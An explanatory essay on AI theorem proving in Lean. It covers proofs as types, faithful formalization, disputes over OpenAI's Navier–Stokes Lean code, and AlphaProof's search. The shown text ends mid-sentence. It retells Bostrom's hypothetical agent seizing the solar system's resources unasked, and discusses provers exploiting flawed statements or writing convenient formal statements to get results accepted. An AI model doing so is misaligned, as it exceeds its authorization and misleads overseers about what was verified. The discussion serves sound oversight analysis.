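# AI theorem proving in Lean: surprising answers without surprising actions

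## Unforeseen answers, unforeseen actions and what a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checks the proofs mechanically. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013, has become the usual proof assistant for AI systems that prove theorems. Such a system starts from a theorem, searches for a proof and outputs text that Lean accepts or rejects. On its website, Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, dates the first big public success to July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By 2026 AI systems were settling questions that mathematicians had left open for decades.

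An AI system can surprise people by what it answers or by what it does. A *novel answer* is an output, such as a proof, that the people who asked for it did not foresee. *Novel means* are unforeseen ways of acting on the world, such as using a tool or resource that nobody meant the system to use.

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is a good example of a novel answer. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős considered *n* points in the plane and the number of pairs among them that can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives substantially more. Most mathematicians came to believe him. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by using algebraic number theory to construct arrangements which, for infinitely many values of *n*, contain many more unit-distance pairs than the grid. "Like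 most people, I was expecting a proof," said Thomas Bloom, one of nine mathematicians who verified the result, in The Indian Express' *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*. According to ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians*, even an improved version, which the mathematician Will Sawin found days later, starts to beat the grid only when the number of points is around a one followed by two million zeroes. That is far too many points for anyone to have found the construction by drawing them.

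A proof's method can be surprising even when its conclusion is not. When Liam Price, a 23-year-old without an advanced degree in mathematics, prompted GPT-5.4 with another of Erdős's problems, the model applied a well-known formula that nobody had thought to use on questions of that type. Earlier attempts had all begun with the same standard moves. Futurism's *Mathematicians Claim Significant Discovery Using ChatGPT* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that the people who tried had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Although the route was unforeseen, it belongs with novel answers, because it consists of mathematics that a reader can follow in full on the page.

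For novel means the best-known illustration is hypothetical, and it happens to concern mathematics as well. In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI agent with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. In the scenario, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* retells, the agent turns the solar system into "computronium" so as to have as much computing power as possible for the problem. Nobody authorized that. The agent's answer, on the other hand, might surprise no one, since mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. (A real proof, in Lean, appeared in November 2026, and the solar system is still there.)

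The distinction matters because people value these systems for finding what people cannot foresee, and a system good at that may also act in ways they cannot foresee. Bloom explained the mathematical successes to The Indian Express by saying that modern mathematicians have depth rather than breadth, so a powerful technique from one field may have applications in another "that all humans have missed". Ignoring the usual boundaries between fields is useful in a proof, but an agent with a network connection might also ignore the boundary between its own computer and somebody else's. If both come from the same breadth of search, it may be hard to get the unforeseen proofs without some unforeseen actions.

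The effect of a wider search depends on what the system can search over. If it can only take steps in a formal proof, a wider search yields stranger proofs and apparently nothing else. We can call this *confinement*, meaning that anything unforeseen about the system's work is in its answer and not in its actions. Formal proof seems to be the clearest case, but checking whether it is one requires a rough understanding of how Lean works.

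### Theorems as types, proofs as terms

Programming languages sort data into types. The number 4 belongs to the type of natural numbers and the word "two" to the type of strings, and a function that takes numbers will not take strings. Lean's reference manual illustrates error messages with an example in which the function "add one" is applied to the string "two". Lean reports that the argument has type String where the function requires type Nat.

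Lean treats mathematical statements in the same way. A statement *p* is a type, and the terms of that type (the expressions that belong to it) are the proofs of *p*. Writing `t : p` asserts that *t* proves *p*, and Lean checks the proof by checking that *t* has type *p*. This idea is usually called the Curry–Howard correspondence, and the lecture notes *A general introduction to type theory* credit it to Church, Curry, Howard and de Bruijn.

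The correspondence is easiest to see with implication. A proof of "if *p* then *q*" should turn any proof of *p* into a proof of *q*, which is what a function from *p* to *q* does, so Lean uses the same arrow for both. An early example in Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, is the theorem `p → q → p`, which means that if *p* holds, then if *q* also holds, *p* holds. Its entire proof is `fun hp => fun hq => hp`, a function that takes a proof of *p*, then a proof of *q*, and returns the first.

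The textbook also explains that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement p as equal, because proofs "carry no information beyond the fact that p is true". Later theorems can use a result, but they cannot depend on how it was proved. A surprising proof therefore has the same consequences inside Lean as a routine proof of the same statement.

Writing long proofs as raw terms is tedious, so Lean users can build them with *tactics*. A tactic is a command that builds part of the term by closing the current goal or transforming it into simpler goals. *Verified Collaboration* (de Moura, 2025) presents proving in Lean as an interactive game in which the displayed goal is the board and each tactic is a move. Some tactics take a small step, such as replacing one side of an equation with the other, while others run a lot of automation.

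The *kernel* is the small part of Lean that checks whether the finished term, translated into a minimal core language, has the theorem's statement as its type. The check is the same whichever tactics, person or AI system produced the term.

That division matters for AI. Lean's textbook explains in its introduction that a computer can help find a proof or help verify one, and that programs built for finding proofs often trade guaranteed correctness for power and speed. If there is a separate check at the end, an unreliable finder's mistakes waste time but are not accepted as theorems.

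*Mathlib* is the shared library of definitions and proved theorems written in Lean. By May 2025, according to de Moura, it had more than 500 contributors and 1.8 million lines. A new proof can cite anything in it, so people and machines don't have to start from the axioms.

### A small theorem, accepted and rejected

A tutorial from the Zuse Institute Berlin, ZIB's *Getting started* (2024), takes as its example the fact that the sum of two even integers is even. Here is one way to write it in Lean, with a slightly shorter proof than the tutorial's:

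```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_two_evens
    (a : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (b : ℤ) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

Everything between the word `theorem` and the sign `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two integers, *a* and *b*, and two hypotheses: `ha` is a proof that *a* is even and `hb` a proof that *b* is even. The conclusion, `Even (a + b)`, comes after the last colon. The word `by` announces tactics, and before the first of them Lean displays this state:

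```
a : ℤ
ha : Even a
b : ℤ
hb : Even b
⊢ Even (a + b)
```

The lines at the top list what the proof may use. The line with the turnstile, `⊢`, is the goal.

Mathlib defines an even number as one that equals *r* + *r* for some *r*. A proof that *a* is even therefore contains two things, a particular integer and a proof that doubling it gives *a*. The first `obtain` unpacks them, naming the integer *s* and the equation *a* = *s* + *s* `hs`. The second does the same for *b*, with *t* and `ht`. Now the goal calls for an integer whose double is *a* + *b*. The line `use s + t` supplies one, which leaves an equation to prove:

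*a* + *b* = (*s* + *t*) + (*s* + *t*).

The tactic `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces *a* and *b* by means of the two equations, and the goal becomes

(*s* + *s*) + (*t* + *t*) = (*s* + *t*) + (*s* + *t*).

Both sides are the same sum in a different order. The tactic `ring` proves identities of this kind from the ordinary laws of algebra, and no goals remain. Together the five tactics have built a term, which is a function that takes two integers and two proofs of evenness and returns the integer *s* + *t* with a proof that its double is *a* + *b*. The kernel checks that this function has the type the statement describes, and Lean accepts the theorem.

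Now suppose that someone writes `use s` in place of `use s + t`. The tactics run as before, but after the rewriting the goal is

(*s* + *s*) + (*t* + *t*) = *s* + *s*,

which is true only if *t* is zero. `ring` cannot prove it. Lean reports an error, displays the goal that remains and does not accept the theorem. A lazier attempt would replace the whole proof by `exact ha`, which offers the proof that *a* is even as a proof that *a* + *b* is even. That fails as a type mismatch, in the same way as the attempt to add one to the word "two".

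Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, with one exception. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof so that people can leave gaps while they work, and Lean accepts it with a warning. In an example in Lean's manual, `sorry` "proves" the statement `False`. So a file that runs without errors proves its theorem only if nobody has left such a gap.

Even this theorem has a proof that few people would think of. Mathlib comes with a command, `exact?`, that searches for existing results which settle the current goal, and for the evenness theorem ZIB shows it suggesting a single line:

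```
exact Int.even_add.mpr { mp := fun a ↦ hb, mpr := fun a ↦ ha }
```

According to the library theorem `Int.even_add`, a sum of two integers is even exactly when "the first is even" and "the second is even" are equivalent. Proving the equivalence requires a function from proofs that *a* is even to proofs that *b* is even, and another function back. Both facts are already hypotheses, so each function ignores its input and returns the hypothesis it needs, and the proof never halves a number. This is a novel answer on a very small scale, and the kernel checks it just as it checks the longer proof.

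### Four conditions for confinement

The evenness example meets four conditions that make confinement plausible. The claim is that a system that meets all four can surprise people only through its answers.

1. A formal statement fixes the question in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set AI systems 68 of Erdős's open problems on these terms: the system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. That leaves room for a surprise like the unit distance result, where everyone expected a proof and got a disproof. It leaves no room for swapping the conjecture for an easier one along the way.

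2. The search touches nothing outside the formal environment. Bostrom's agent violates this condition, and no check on its proof would reveal the violation. The kernel examines a term, and the term carries no record of the machines, files or messages that went into finding it. A proof from a laptop and a proof from a dismantled solar system could agree character for character.

3. The output is inert text, meaning that it does nothing when someone opens or checks it. A Lean file does not meet this condition automatically. Lean is a programming language, its users write new tactics in Lean itself, and to process a file that contains such a tactic is to run somebody's code. A finished proof, exported without the surrounding program, is a better candidate. When the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the Riemann hypothesis proof they worked from an inert export for this reason, according to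 Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026): the original source files might have contained malicious code.

4. A sound mechanical check decides acceptance. "Sound" means that the check never passes an invalid proof. The unit distance disproof did not meet this condition at first, since its standing rested on the nine mathematicians who had read it; Lean FRO dates the submission of a Lean version, 1.2 million lines long, to July 2026. Readers miss things. On October 6, 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI, and the next day it withdrew three of them, because a sign error in one had invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two relied on, as The Indian Express reported. Readers also supply things. GPT-5.4's raw proof for Price was "actually quite poor", in the words of the Stanford mathematician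 Jared Lichtman, and an expert had to work out what it was trying to say. A type checker does no such repairs, and good prose does not sway it.

The formal statement and the check make Lean impressive. They determine which answers count, but they don't limit what a system does to find one. Confinement in the strict sense depends on the other two conditions, the closed search and the inert output, and Lean by itself guarantees neither. A strict check might even make those two conditions harder to maintain. If the theorem is hard and bluffing doesn't work, extra computing power or a way around the check becomes more useful to a system that searches for whatever gets its output accepted. The following sections cover each condition in turn, starting with the formal statement.

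## How a problem becomes a formal statement, and how the statement can miss the problem

A formal statement sets in advance what has to be proved, but it can differ from the problem people had in mind. That problem may be written in a paper or known only to the mathematicians who work on the subject, and someone has to translate it into Lean. The kernel checks a proof only against the translated statement. If the translation is wrong, the kernel will still accept a valid proof of it.

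### Three statements that look right

Every function in Lean returns a value for every input of the right type. Nobody has to prove that a subtraction or a division makes sense before writing it, but some of the values are odd. Subtraction on the natural numbers has to return a natural number, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose someone wants to state the twin prime conjecture, the open problem of whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and writes the part of this theorem before `:=`.

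```
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧
      p ≠ q ∧ p - q ≤ 2 := by
  obtain ⟨p, hp, pp⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (N + 1)
  obtain ⟨q, hq, pq⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (p + 1)
  exact ⟨p, q, by omega, by omega, pp, pq, by omega, by omega⟩
```

In words, the statement is that above every number *N* there are two different primes whose difference is at most 2. The last three lines prove it with Euclid's theorem that there is always a larger prime, which gives a prime *p* above *N* and then a prime *q* above *p*. In Lean's natural numbers, the smaller minus the larger is 0, which is at most 2. (The tactic `omega` does this arithmetic.) The statement seems to match the twin prime conjecture because two primes above 2 cannot differ by 1, so a prover that found this proof would appear to have solved a great open problem with mathematics more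 than two thousand years old. Replacing the last two conditions with `q = p + 2` gives the actual conjecture, which is still open.

Division has a similar convention. In Mathlib, dividing a real number by zero returns zero.

```
theorem sum_of_ratios (a b : ℝ) (h : 0 ≤ a * b) :
    2 ≤ a / b + b / a := by sorry
```

On paper this is a true and easy theorem. A reader assumes that neither number is zero, because otherwise the fractions make no sense, so the hypothesis means that *a* and *b* have the same sign. In Lean, either number can be zero. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, both fractions are 0 and the inequality becomes 2 ≤ 0. A system allowed to prove or disprove the statement will disprove it with this example.

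The last trap is a hypothesis that nothing satisfies. Someone might want to ask whether every countdown passes through a perfect square.

```
theorem countdown (a : ℕ → ℕ) (h : ∀ n, a (n + 1) < a n) :
    ∃ n, IsSquare (a n) := by sorry
```

The answer should be no, because the countdown "3, 2" contains no square. But a function from ℕ to ℕ has a value for every natural number, so `h` describes a countdown that never stops and never goes below zero, which is impossible. A prover can therefore derive a contradiction from `h`. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the prover can conclude that the countdown contains a square without finding one.

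A prover exploits a flawed statement by running the same search it runs on a good one. It doesn't need to detect the flaw or intend to exploit it. The search ends sooner because the statement is easier to prove than expected.

### Machine translation and its errors

People used to do all the translation into Lean by hand. *Autoformalization* is machine translation of ordinary mathematics into formal statements or proofs. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that go by this name.

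The easier task is to write a Lean proof of a theorem that someone has already translated correctly into Lean, using an ordinary written proof as a guide. The AI system drafts a proof, Lean checks it, and the system revises it until Lean accepts it without `sorry` or extra axioms. The harder task is to translate a whole text into Lean while preserving the meaning of every definition, theorem and proof. Lean's check is enough to establish whether a system has done the easier task, but for the harder task it shows only that the output is valid Lean.

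Even the easier task can mislead people about what Lean has checked. Bastounis and colleagues took the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and wrote a wrong proof of it, which factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². (At *x* = 0 that product is −1.) They gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra as their own and asked for it in Lean. The model found the right factors and returned a correct Lean proof. Someone who saw that Lean had accepted it could wrongly conclude that the original proof was correct. In a second test, the written proof was correct, but the model still replaced it with a different one.

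The share of translations that compile is easy to measure, but it isn't the share that are faithful, since all three of the bad statements above compile. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to read a translation to tell whether it is faithful, unless there is a trusted formal version to compare it with. In that case, Lean can check a proof that the two are equivalent. Small tests also help. Asking for one sequence that satisfies the hypothesis of `countdown` would have exposed the problem at once, and so would a suspiciously quick proof of the twin prime conjecture. Translating the Lean back into English helps less than it seems to, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, because someone then has to check the second translation.

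They also argue that no system can get this right in every case. Whether a mathematical expression is well defined can depend on the answer to a hard computational question. By their analysis, this makes resolving ambiguities harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can do. This worst-case result rules out a translator that is right about every conceivable text, but gives little indication of how often a good system goes wrong on the statements mathematicians write.

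Some misreadings happen before anyone formalizes a problem. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Nobody had misunderstood the problems themselves, so stating them precisely in Lean would not have prevented the mistake. A theorem's type contains no information about whether someone has already proved it.

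### What the Clay Institute asked

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is a harder case because the problem's owners themselves wrote the statement that the system proved.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. With *u* for the velocity of the fluid at each point and time, *p* for the pressure and *f* for an external force, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*,  div *u* = 0.

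The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The terms on the right are, in order, friction inside the fluid, whose strength is the viscosity *ν*, pressure, and the external force. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible. A solution *blows up* if the motion starts smooth and the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so the equations would stop describing fluids at a blow-up. Viscosity tends to smooth out motion, but for about ninety years mathematicians did not know whether it always does so fast enough to prevent a blow-up.

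In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The official description is Charles Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (the institute's copy dates from 2022). It calls for a proof of any one of four statements:

| | In infinite space | In space that repeats periodically |
|---|---|---|
| With no external force, every smooth start leads to a smooth solution for all time | A | B |
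| For some smooth start and some smooth external force, no such solution exists | C | D |

In C and D the solver may choose the force, within limits. It must be smooth, and in C it must also decay rapidly at large distances and late times, so a solver can't succeed simply by putting in an infinite force. Fefferman said he offered four versions to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

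Because of this leeway, C is not the negation of A, although the two look like opposites. If some unforced flow blew up, C would follow, because zero is a permissible force. But C does not imply that an unforced flow blows up. Unforced flows might always stay smooth while a carefully chosen force makes a flow blow up, and then A and C would both be true.

Even this text needed an erratum, which adds that in the periodic versions the pressure must be periodic as well as the velocity. Readers who know the subject assume such conditions automatically, but a Lean statement has to include them explicitly.

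### What OpenAI proved

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had established C and D. The written proof, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is 166 pages long and came with a Lean version. Its main theorem is that for every positive viscosity, some smooth force that is zero outside a bounded region of space and time makes the speed of a fluid initially at rest become unbounded at time 1, while the fluid's total energy stays bounded.

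Because the equation includes a force *f*, any incompressible motion satisfies it if we define *f* as whatever is left over when the motion is substituted in. The hard part is finding a motion that blows up but leaves a smooth *f*. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow without bound as the blow-up approaches, and they have to cancel so exactly that *f* has no singularity.

OpenAI's system built this motion around a vortex. Fluid spirals in towards an axis and escapes along it, and the core contracts into an increasingly slender column. Whenever the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the core's radius falls by a factor of 10, its height falls by slightly less, and the speed rises by slightly more than 10. The volume therefore falls by a little under 1,000, while the square of the speed rises by a little over 100. The core's energy scales with the product of the two,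 so it shrinks while the speed grows without bound.

Around the core is a ring where the vortex joins the calmer fluid outside, and there the leftover force becomes infinite, so it is not smooth. The construction adds trains of small oscillating pulses in the ring, which draw energy from the shear of the vortex. On average, the pulses carry momentum in the amounts needed to cancel the singular part of the force. Further corrections remove what is still singular. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains this cancellation in a rewriting of the argument for human readers, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) covers the background flow.

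To get from this flow to statement C, the written proof must also rule out any other smooth flow with the same start and the same force. Its uniqueness lemma does this by showing that any such flow would have to agree with the one constructed, and so would blow up too.

### Whether it was the right problem

Joseph Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Scientific American, September 2026) reports that many mathematicians were disappointed with the choice of C. Most experts think about the problem without the force and want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but "the most important problem is unsolved".

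The fluid in this construction starts at rest, and *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) shows why that makes the force indispensable. A conservative force, meaning one that pressure can balance completely, does no net work on an incompressible fluid, so a fluid that starts with no energy stays still. Gravity, the most familiar external force, is conservative, so it could not have set this fluid moving.

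*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) shows that starting the fluid already spinning and then switching the force off cannot produce a blow-up if the flow shares two features with OpenAI's: certain bounds on how fast the velocity grows, and a core that is exactly symmetric about its axis. The proof assumes that the force is *analytic*, which means that its values near one point determine it everywhere nearby. A zero force meets this condition. The velocity is then analytic too, so the surrounding fluid must share the core's symmetry, and the paper proves that symmetric flows within those bounds do not blow up.

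Howlett takes this to show that OpenAI's method can never answer the unforced question. The theorem is a little narrower, because it covers only constructions with both features and might not rule out a flow that lacks one. Constantin and colleagues also say they did not verify OpenAI's proof. Still, the theorem is good reason to doubt that small adjustments to this vortex could prove the negation of A or of B.

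Howlett grants the straightforward defence that C was on the list. Under the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, a solution has to solve the problem "as it is defined in its official Problem description", and a forced blow-up does. (OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.) The forced version is also more than a technicality. Diego Córdoba, who had spent years constructing forced blow-ups with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, pointed out to Howlett that every fluid we know of is under some external force.

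Howlett also writes that the model "found and exploited a loophole". OpenAI's account does not support this. Its staff gave versions A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so people chose the forced reading and gave it to the system, 26 years after Fefferman had written it down. People did not foresee the construction, however. Howlett's article presents it as the completion of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme, but several groups of experts had come to think otherwise, according to later reporting by Scientific American that the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed in October in *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*. The mathematician Gonzalo Cao-Labora said that the resemblance might be largely superficial.

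On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. It described this as part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven prize problems. Peter Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), a hostile blog post, replies that the official description by Jaffe and Witten excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution to the existence part unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. According to Woit, the Lean code proves only this weak existence, without those properties. If he is right, the Yang–Mills result falls short of the official wording, whereas the Navier–Stokes result meets the wording but falls short of what many mathematicians wanted. Better Lean could not have settled the complaint about Navier–Stokes, because that complaint is about statement C itself rather than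 its translation.

### One theorem, two proofs

Another dispute is about what Lean checked. The agents finished their proof on September 5, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it. OpenAI described the published code as "formalizations of the results presented in" its papers. In October Bastounis and colleagues compared the code with the written proof and found that the two do not correspond.

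One of their examples is a lemma about undoing a directional derivative. Controlling a given number of derivatives of the answer requires controlling more derivatives of the input. The written lemma requires four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem requires five because its proof relies on a different infinite series. The Lean version is therefore weaker, and Lean has not checked the lemma as printed. The difference probably does no harm to the final theorem, since the functions involved are smooth and so have derivatives of every order.

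The other example is in the uniqueness lemma. Both versions need a bound on how much the pressure contributes to the difference between two solutions. The written proof gets it by citing a standard theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof distributes the factors differently and works in a setting where the fact it needs is easy to prove. The resulting inequality has an extra term that the written one lacks. A Lean proof cannot cite a textbook, and this approach may have taken less work than formalizing the cited theorem.

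Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check gives no assurance that the written proof is right, though they don't claim it is wrong. They recommend that referees treat it like any other paper. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team took two weeks of detailed checking to notice the discrepancy, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* gives OpenAI's explanation that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

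This hardly matters for the truth of the theorem, because one valid proof is enough, but it does matter for people trying to learn from the proof. Mathematicians told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that they believed the written proof was technically correct but could learn very little from it. A reader who gets stuck on page 96 may reasonably but wrongly think that Lean has verified that page.

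A mismatch in the final statement would be far more serious than one in a lemma. If the theorem in the Lean file differed from Fefferman's C, the check would not show that the prize problem had been solved, even if the proof was sound. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that the code was public, but that by September 20 its author had found no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled it and confirmed that the formal statements were C and D. Anders Hansen, who co-wrote the October paper, thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times. His view is reassuring because he is a critic who has read much of it, but it does not replace an audit.

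### Fixing the statement first

The Lean community had anticipated this kind of problem. In December 2025 Jason Rute, a former mathematician, opened a forum discussion, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, and argued for "challenge files". A challenge file contains the target theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. If people publish it before anyone starts searching for a proof, a program can compare its statement with the one in a submission and detect whether the prover has substituted an easier theorem. As Rute acknowledged, the target may itself be wrong, so someone trustworthy has to write it and other people have to read it.

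This is practical for famous conjectures, which many people are willing to read closely. Elliot Glazer thought people had already thoroughly scrutinized Mathlib's formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. It is much less practical for what Timothy Chow, in the same discussion, called a "random" lemma in a preprint, where an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the printed one. The lemmas in OpenAI's paper are of this kind.

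Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures is a public collection of open problems stated in Lean, which is close to what Rute had in mind. Its weakness is its definitions, since a conjecture about planar graphs can be no more accurate than the definition of a planar graph it relies on. Joseph Myers counted over 4,000 lines of material in the collection that still had to move into Mathlib, where more people would review and use it. He added that a definition needs enough theorems about it to show that it means what its author intended. Yaël Dillies, whom DeepMind was paying to work on this, was writing such theorems for definitions common in Erdős's problems, including planar graphs.

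Even after the statement is fixed, a prover can answer it in a way that nobody expected, as with the twin primes. By the definitions in the previous section, this is a novel answer. The system only outputs a proof, and anyone who reads it can see where the statement went wrong, so the proof can be useful for finding the error. Still, a novel answer has something in common with novel means. The system gets credit for something people didn't want because their words didn't match their intentions, and an agent that uses a resource nobody meant it to use may be relying on the same sort of mismatch.

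The comparison gets closer when the system writes the formal statement as well as the proof. It then has some influence over what Lean checks, and it can get a result accepted by misreading the problem in a convenient way. This all happens in text, so it is at most a very small case of novel means, but the formal statement no longer does the job it has in the first condition for confinement. The Navier–Stokes run is close to this situation. People fixed the question in English beforehand and even pointed some of the agents to C. But another OpenAI model apparently wrote the Lean version afterwards, so someone outside the company has to compare it with Fefferman's text.

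## How AlphaProof and its successors search for proofs inside Lean

Once people have fixed a formal statement, a system can look for a proof by trying one tactic after another in Lean and seeing the result of each, as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method in Nature as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, sixteen months after the olympiad result that made AlphaProof famous. They adapted it from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

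### Eighty million practice problems

A prover needs many different theorems to practise on, whereas AlphaZero could start every game from the same position. People had written far too few theorems in Lean, so the team trained a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate problems into it. The model turned about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. It was right 60% of the time on a test set of 50 olympiad problems, so a large share of the 80 million statements may be mistranslated. These errors do little harm in training, because trying to prove or refute a mistranslated statement is still useful practice.

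AlphaProof's central component is a neural network with three billion parameters. It takes the hypotheses and goals that Lean displays to a human user, and outputs a handful of tactics to try next and an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs. The network learned first from a large body of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof states in Mathlib, each paired with the tactic that a person used there.

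In the practice phase that followed, a scheduling program picked a statement, decided at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or refute it, and set a limit on the search. The steps of a proof or refutation became training data only if Lean verified it. The program more often picked statements that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it raised the limit after a failure. This phase took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. The translation took about another 100,000 chip-days.

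### The reward and the search rule

Every tactic costs one point, so the reward at each step is *r* = −1. There is no bonus for finishing, but finishing stops the cost, and the network learns only from results that Lean has accepted. If a proof needs *T* more tactics, the total still to come, known as the return, is *G* = −*T*. When a tactic splits the goal into several subgoals, only the longest branch counts:

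*G* = −1 + min(*G*₁, …, *G*ₖ).

Hubert and colleagues preferred the minimum over the branches because it encourages splits into parts of similar difficulty, although adding up all the branches would have been more natural.

The search builds a tree whose nodes are proof states and whose branches are tactics. It starts from the theorem and, at each state *s*, follows the tactic *a* with the highest value of

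*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*(*s*) · *π*(*a* | *s*)^(1/*τ*) · √*N* / (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1).

When it reaches an unexplored state, it samples six tactics from the network, discards those that Lean rejects, and uses the network's estimate for the new state to update the scores along the path. Then it starts again from the initial state.

The first term measures how promising a tactic looks. *V*(*s*, *a*) is the negative of the current estimate of the number of steps left, counting *a*. *Q* = *γ*^(−*V* − 1), with *γ* = 0.99. A tactic that finishes the goal has *V* = −1 and *Q* = 1. A tactic that leaves nine more steps has *V* = −10 and *Q* ≈ 0.91.

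The second term gives a bonus to tactics the search has rarely tried. *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the search has tried *a* at *s*, and *N* is the total for all the tactics there. The factor *c*(*s*) starts at about 0.001 and grows slowly with the number of visits. *π* is the network's probability for the tactic, but with the published setting *τ* = 200, a tactic with a probability of 1% gets almost the same bonus as one with 50%. The network therefore influences the search mainly through the tactics it proposes and its estimates of the distance left.

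### A short search by hand

Take the theorem that *n*(*n* + 1) is even for every natural number *n*. Mathlib already contains it, but suppose the network does not propose citing it. The constants below come from the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, but the tactics and the network's estimates are illustrative.

1. The network estimates four steps and proposes several tactics. Lean rejects `omega`. It accepts `ring_nf`, which multiplies out the product and leaves the goal "*n* + *n*² is even". It also accepts `rcases Nat.even_or_odd n with h | h`, which splits the problem into a case where *n* is even and a case where *n* is odd.

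2. The search scores an untried tactic as 32 steps worse than the estimate for the state it starts from. Both surviving tactics therefore have *V* = −36 and *Q* = 0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.70. The network gives `ring_nf` a slightly higher probability, so the search tries it first. The network then estimates 40 steps from the new goal, which makes *V* = −41 and *Q* = 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67. That is below 0.70, and the bonuses are still tiny, so the search switches to `rcases`.

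3. The proof needs both cases. At such a point the rule uses 1 − *Q* in place of *Q*, so that the harder subgoal comes first, since work on the easy one is wasted if the hard one is hopeless. Suppose that the estimates are one step for the even case and three for the odd case. Then 1 − *Q* is 0 and about 0.02, and the search turns to the odd case.

4. There, `have h' := h.add_odd odd_one` records that *n* + 1 is even, because it is the sum of two odd numbers. Then `exact h'.mul_left n` closes the subgoal, because any multiple of an even number is even.

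5. In the even case, `exact h.mul_right (n + 1)` does the same in one step.

The finished proof is

```
theorem consecutive_product (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  rcases Nat.even_or_odd n with h | h
  · exact h.mul_right (n + 1)
  · have h' := h.add_odd odd_one
    exact h'.mul_left n
```

The proof contains four tactics, but its return is −1 + min(−1, −2) = −3. The detour through `ring_nf` appears neither in the proof nor in the training data that AlphaProof extracts from it.

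AlphaProof can't prove some theorems this way, however long it searches. For those, it uses another method, called test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the theorem, such as special cases, generalizations and lemmas that might help. For the theorem above, one variant might be that *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) is divisible by 3. AlphaProof then repeats the whole training loop on the variants and the original, which produces a network specialized in that one problem.

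Hubert and colleagues measured what the extra computation achieves on 258 past olympiad problems, none of them geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition:

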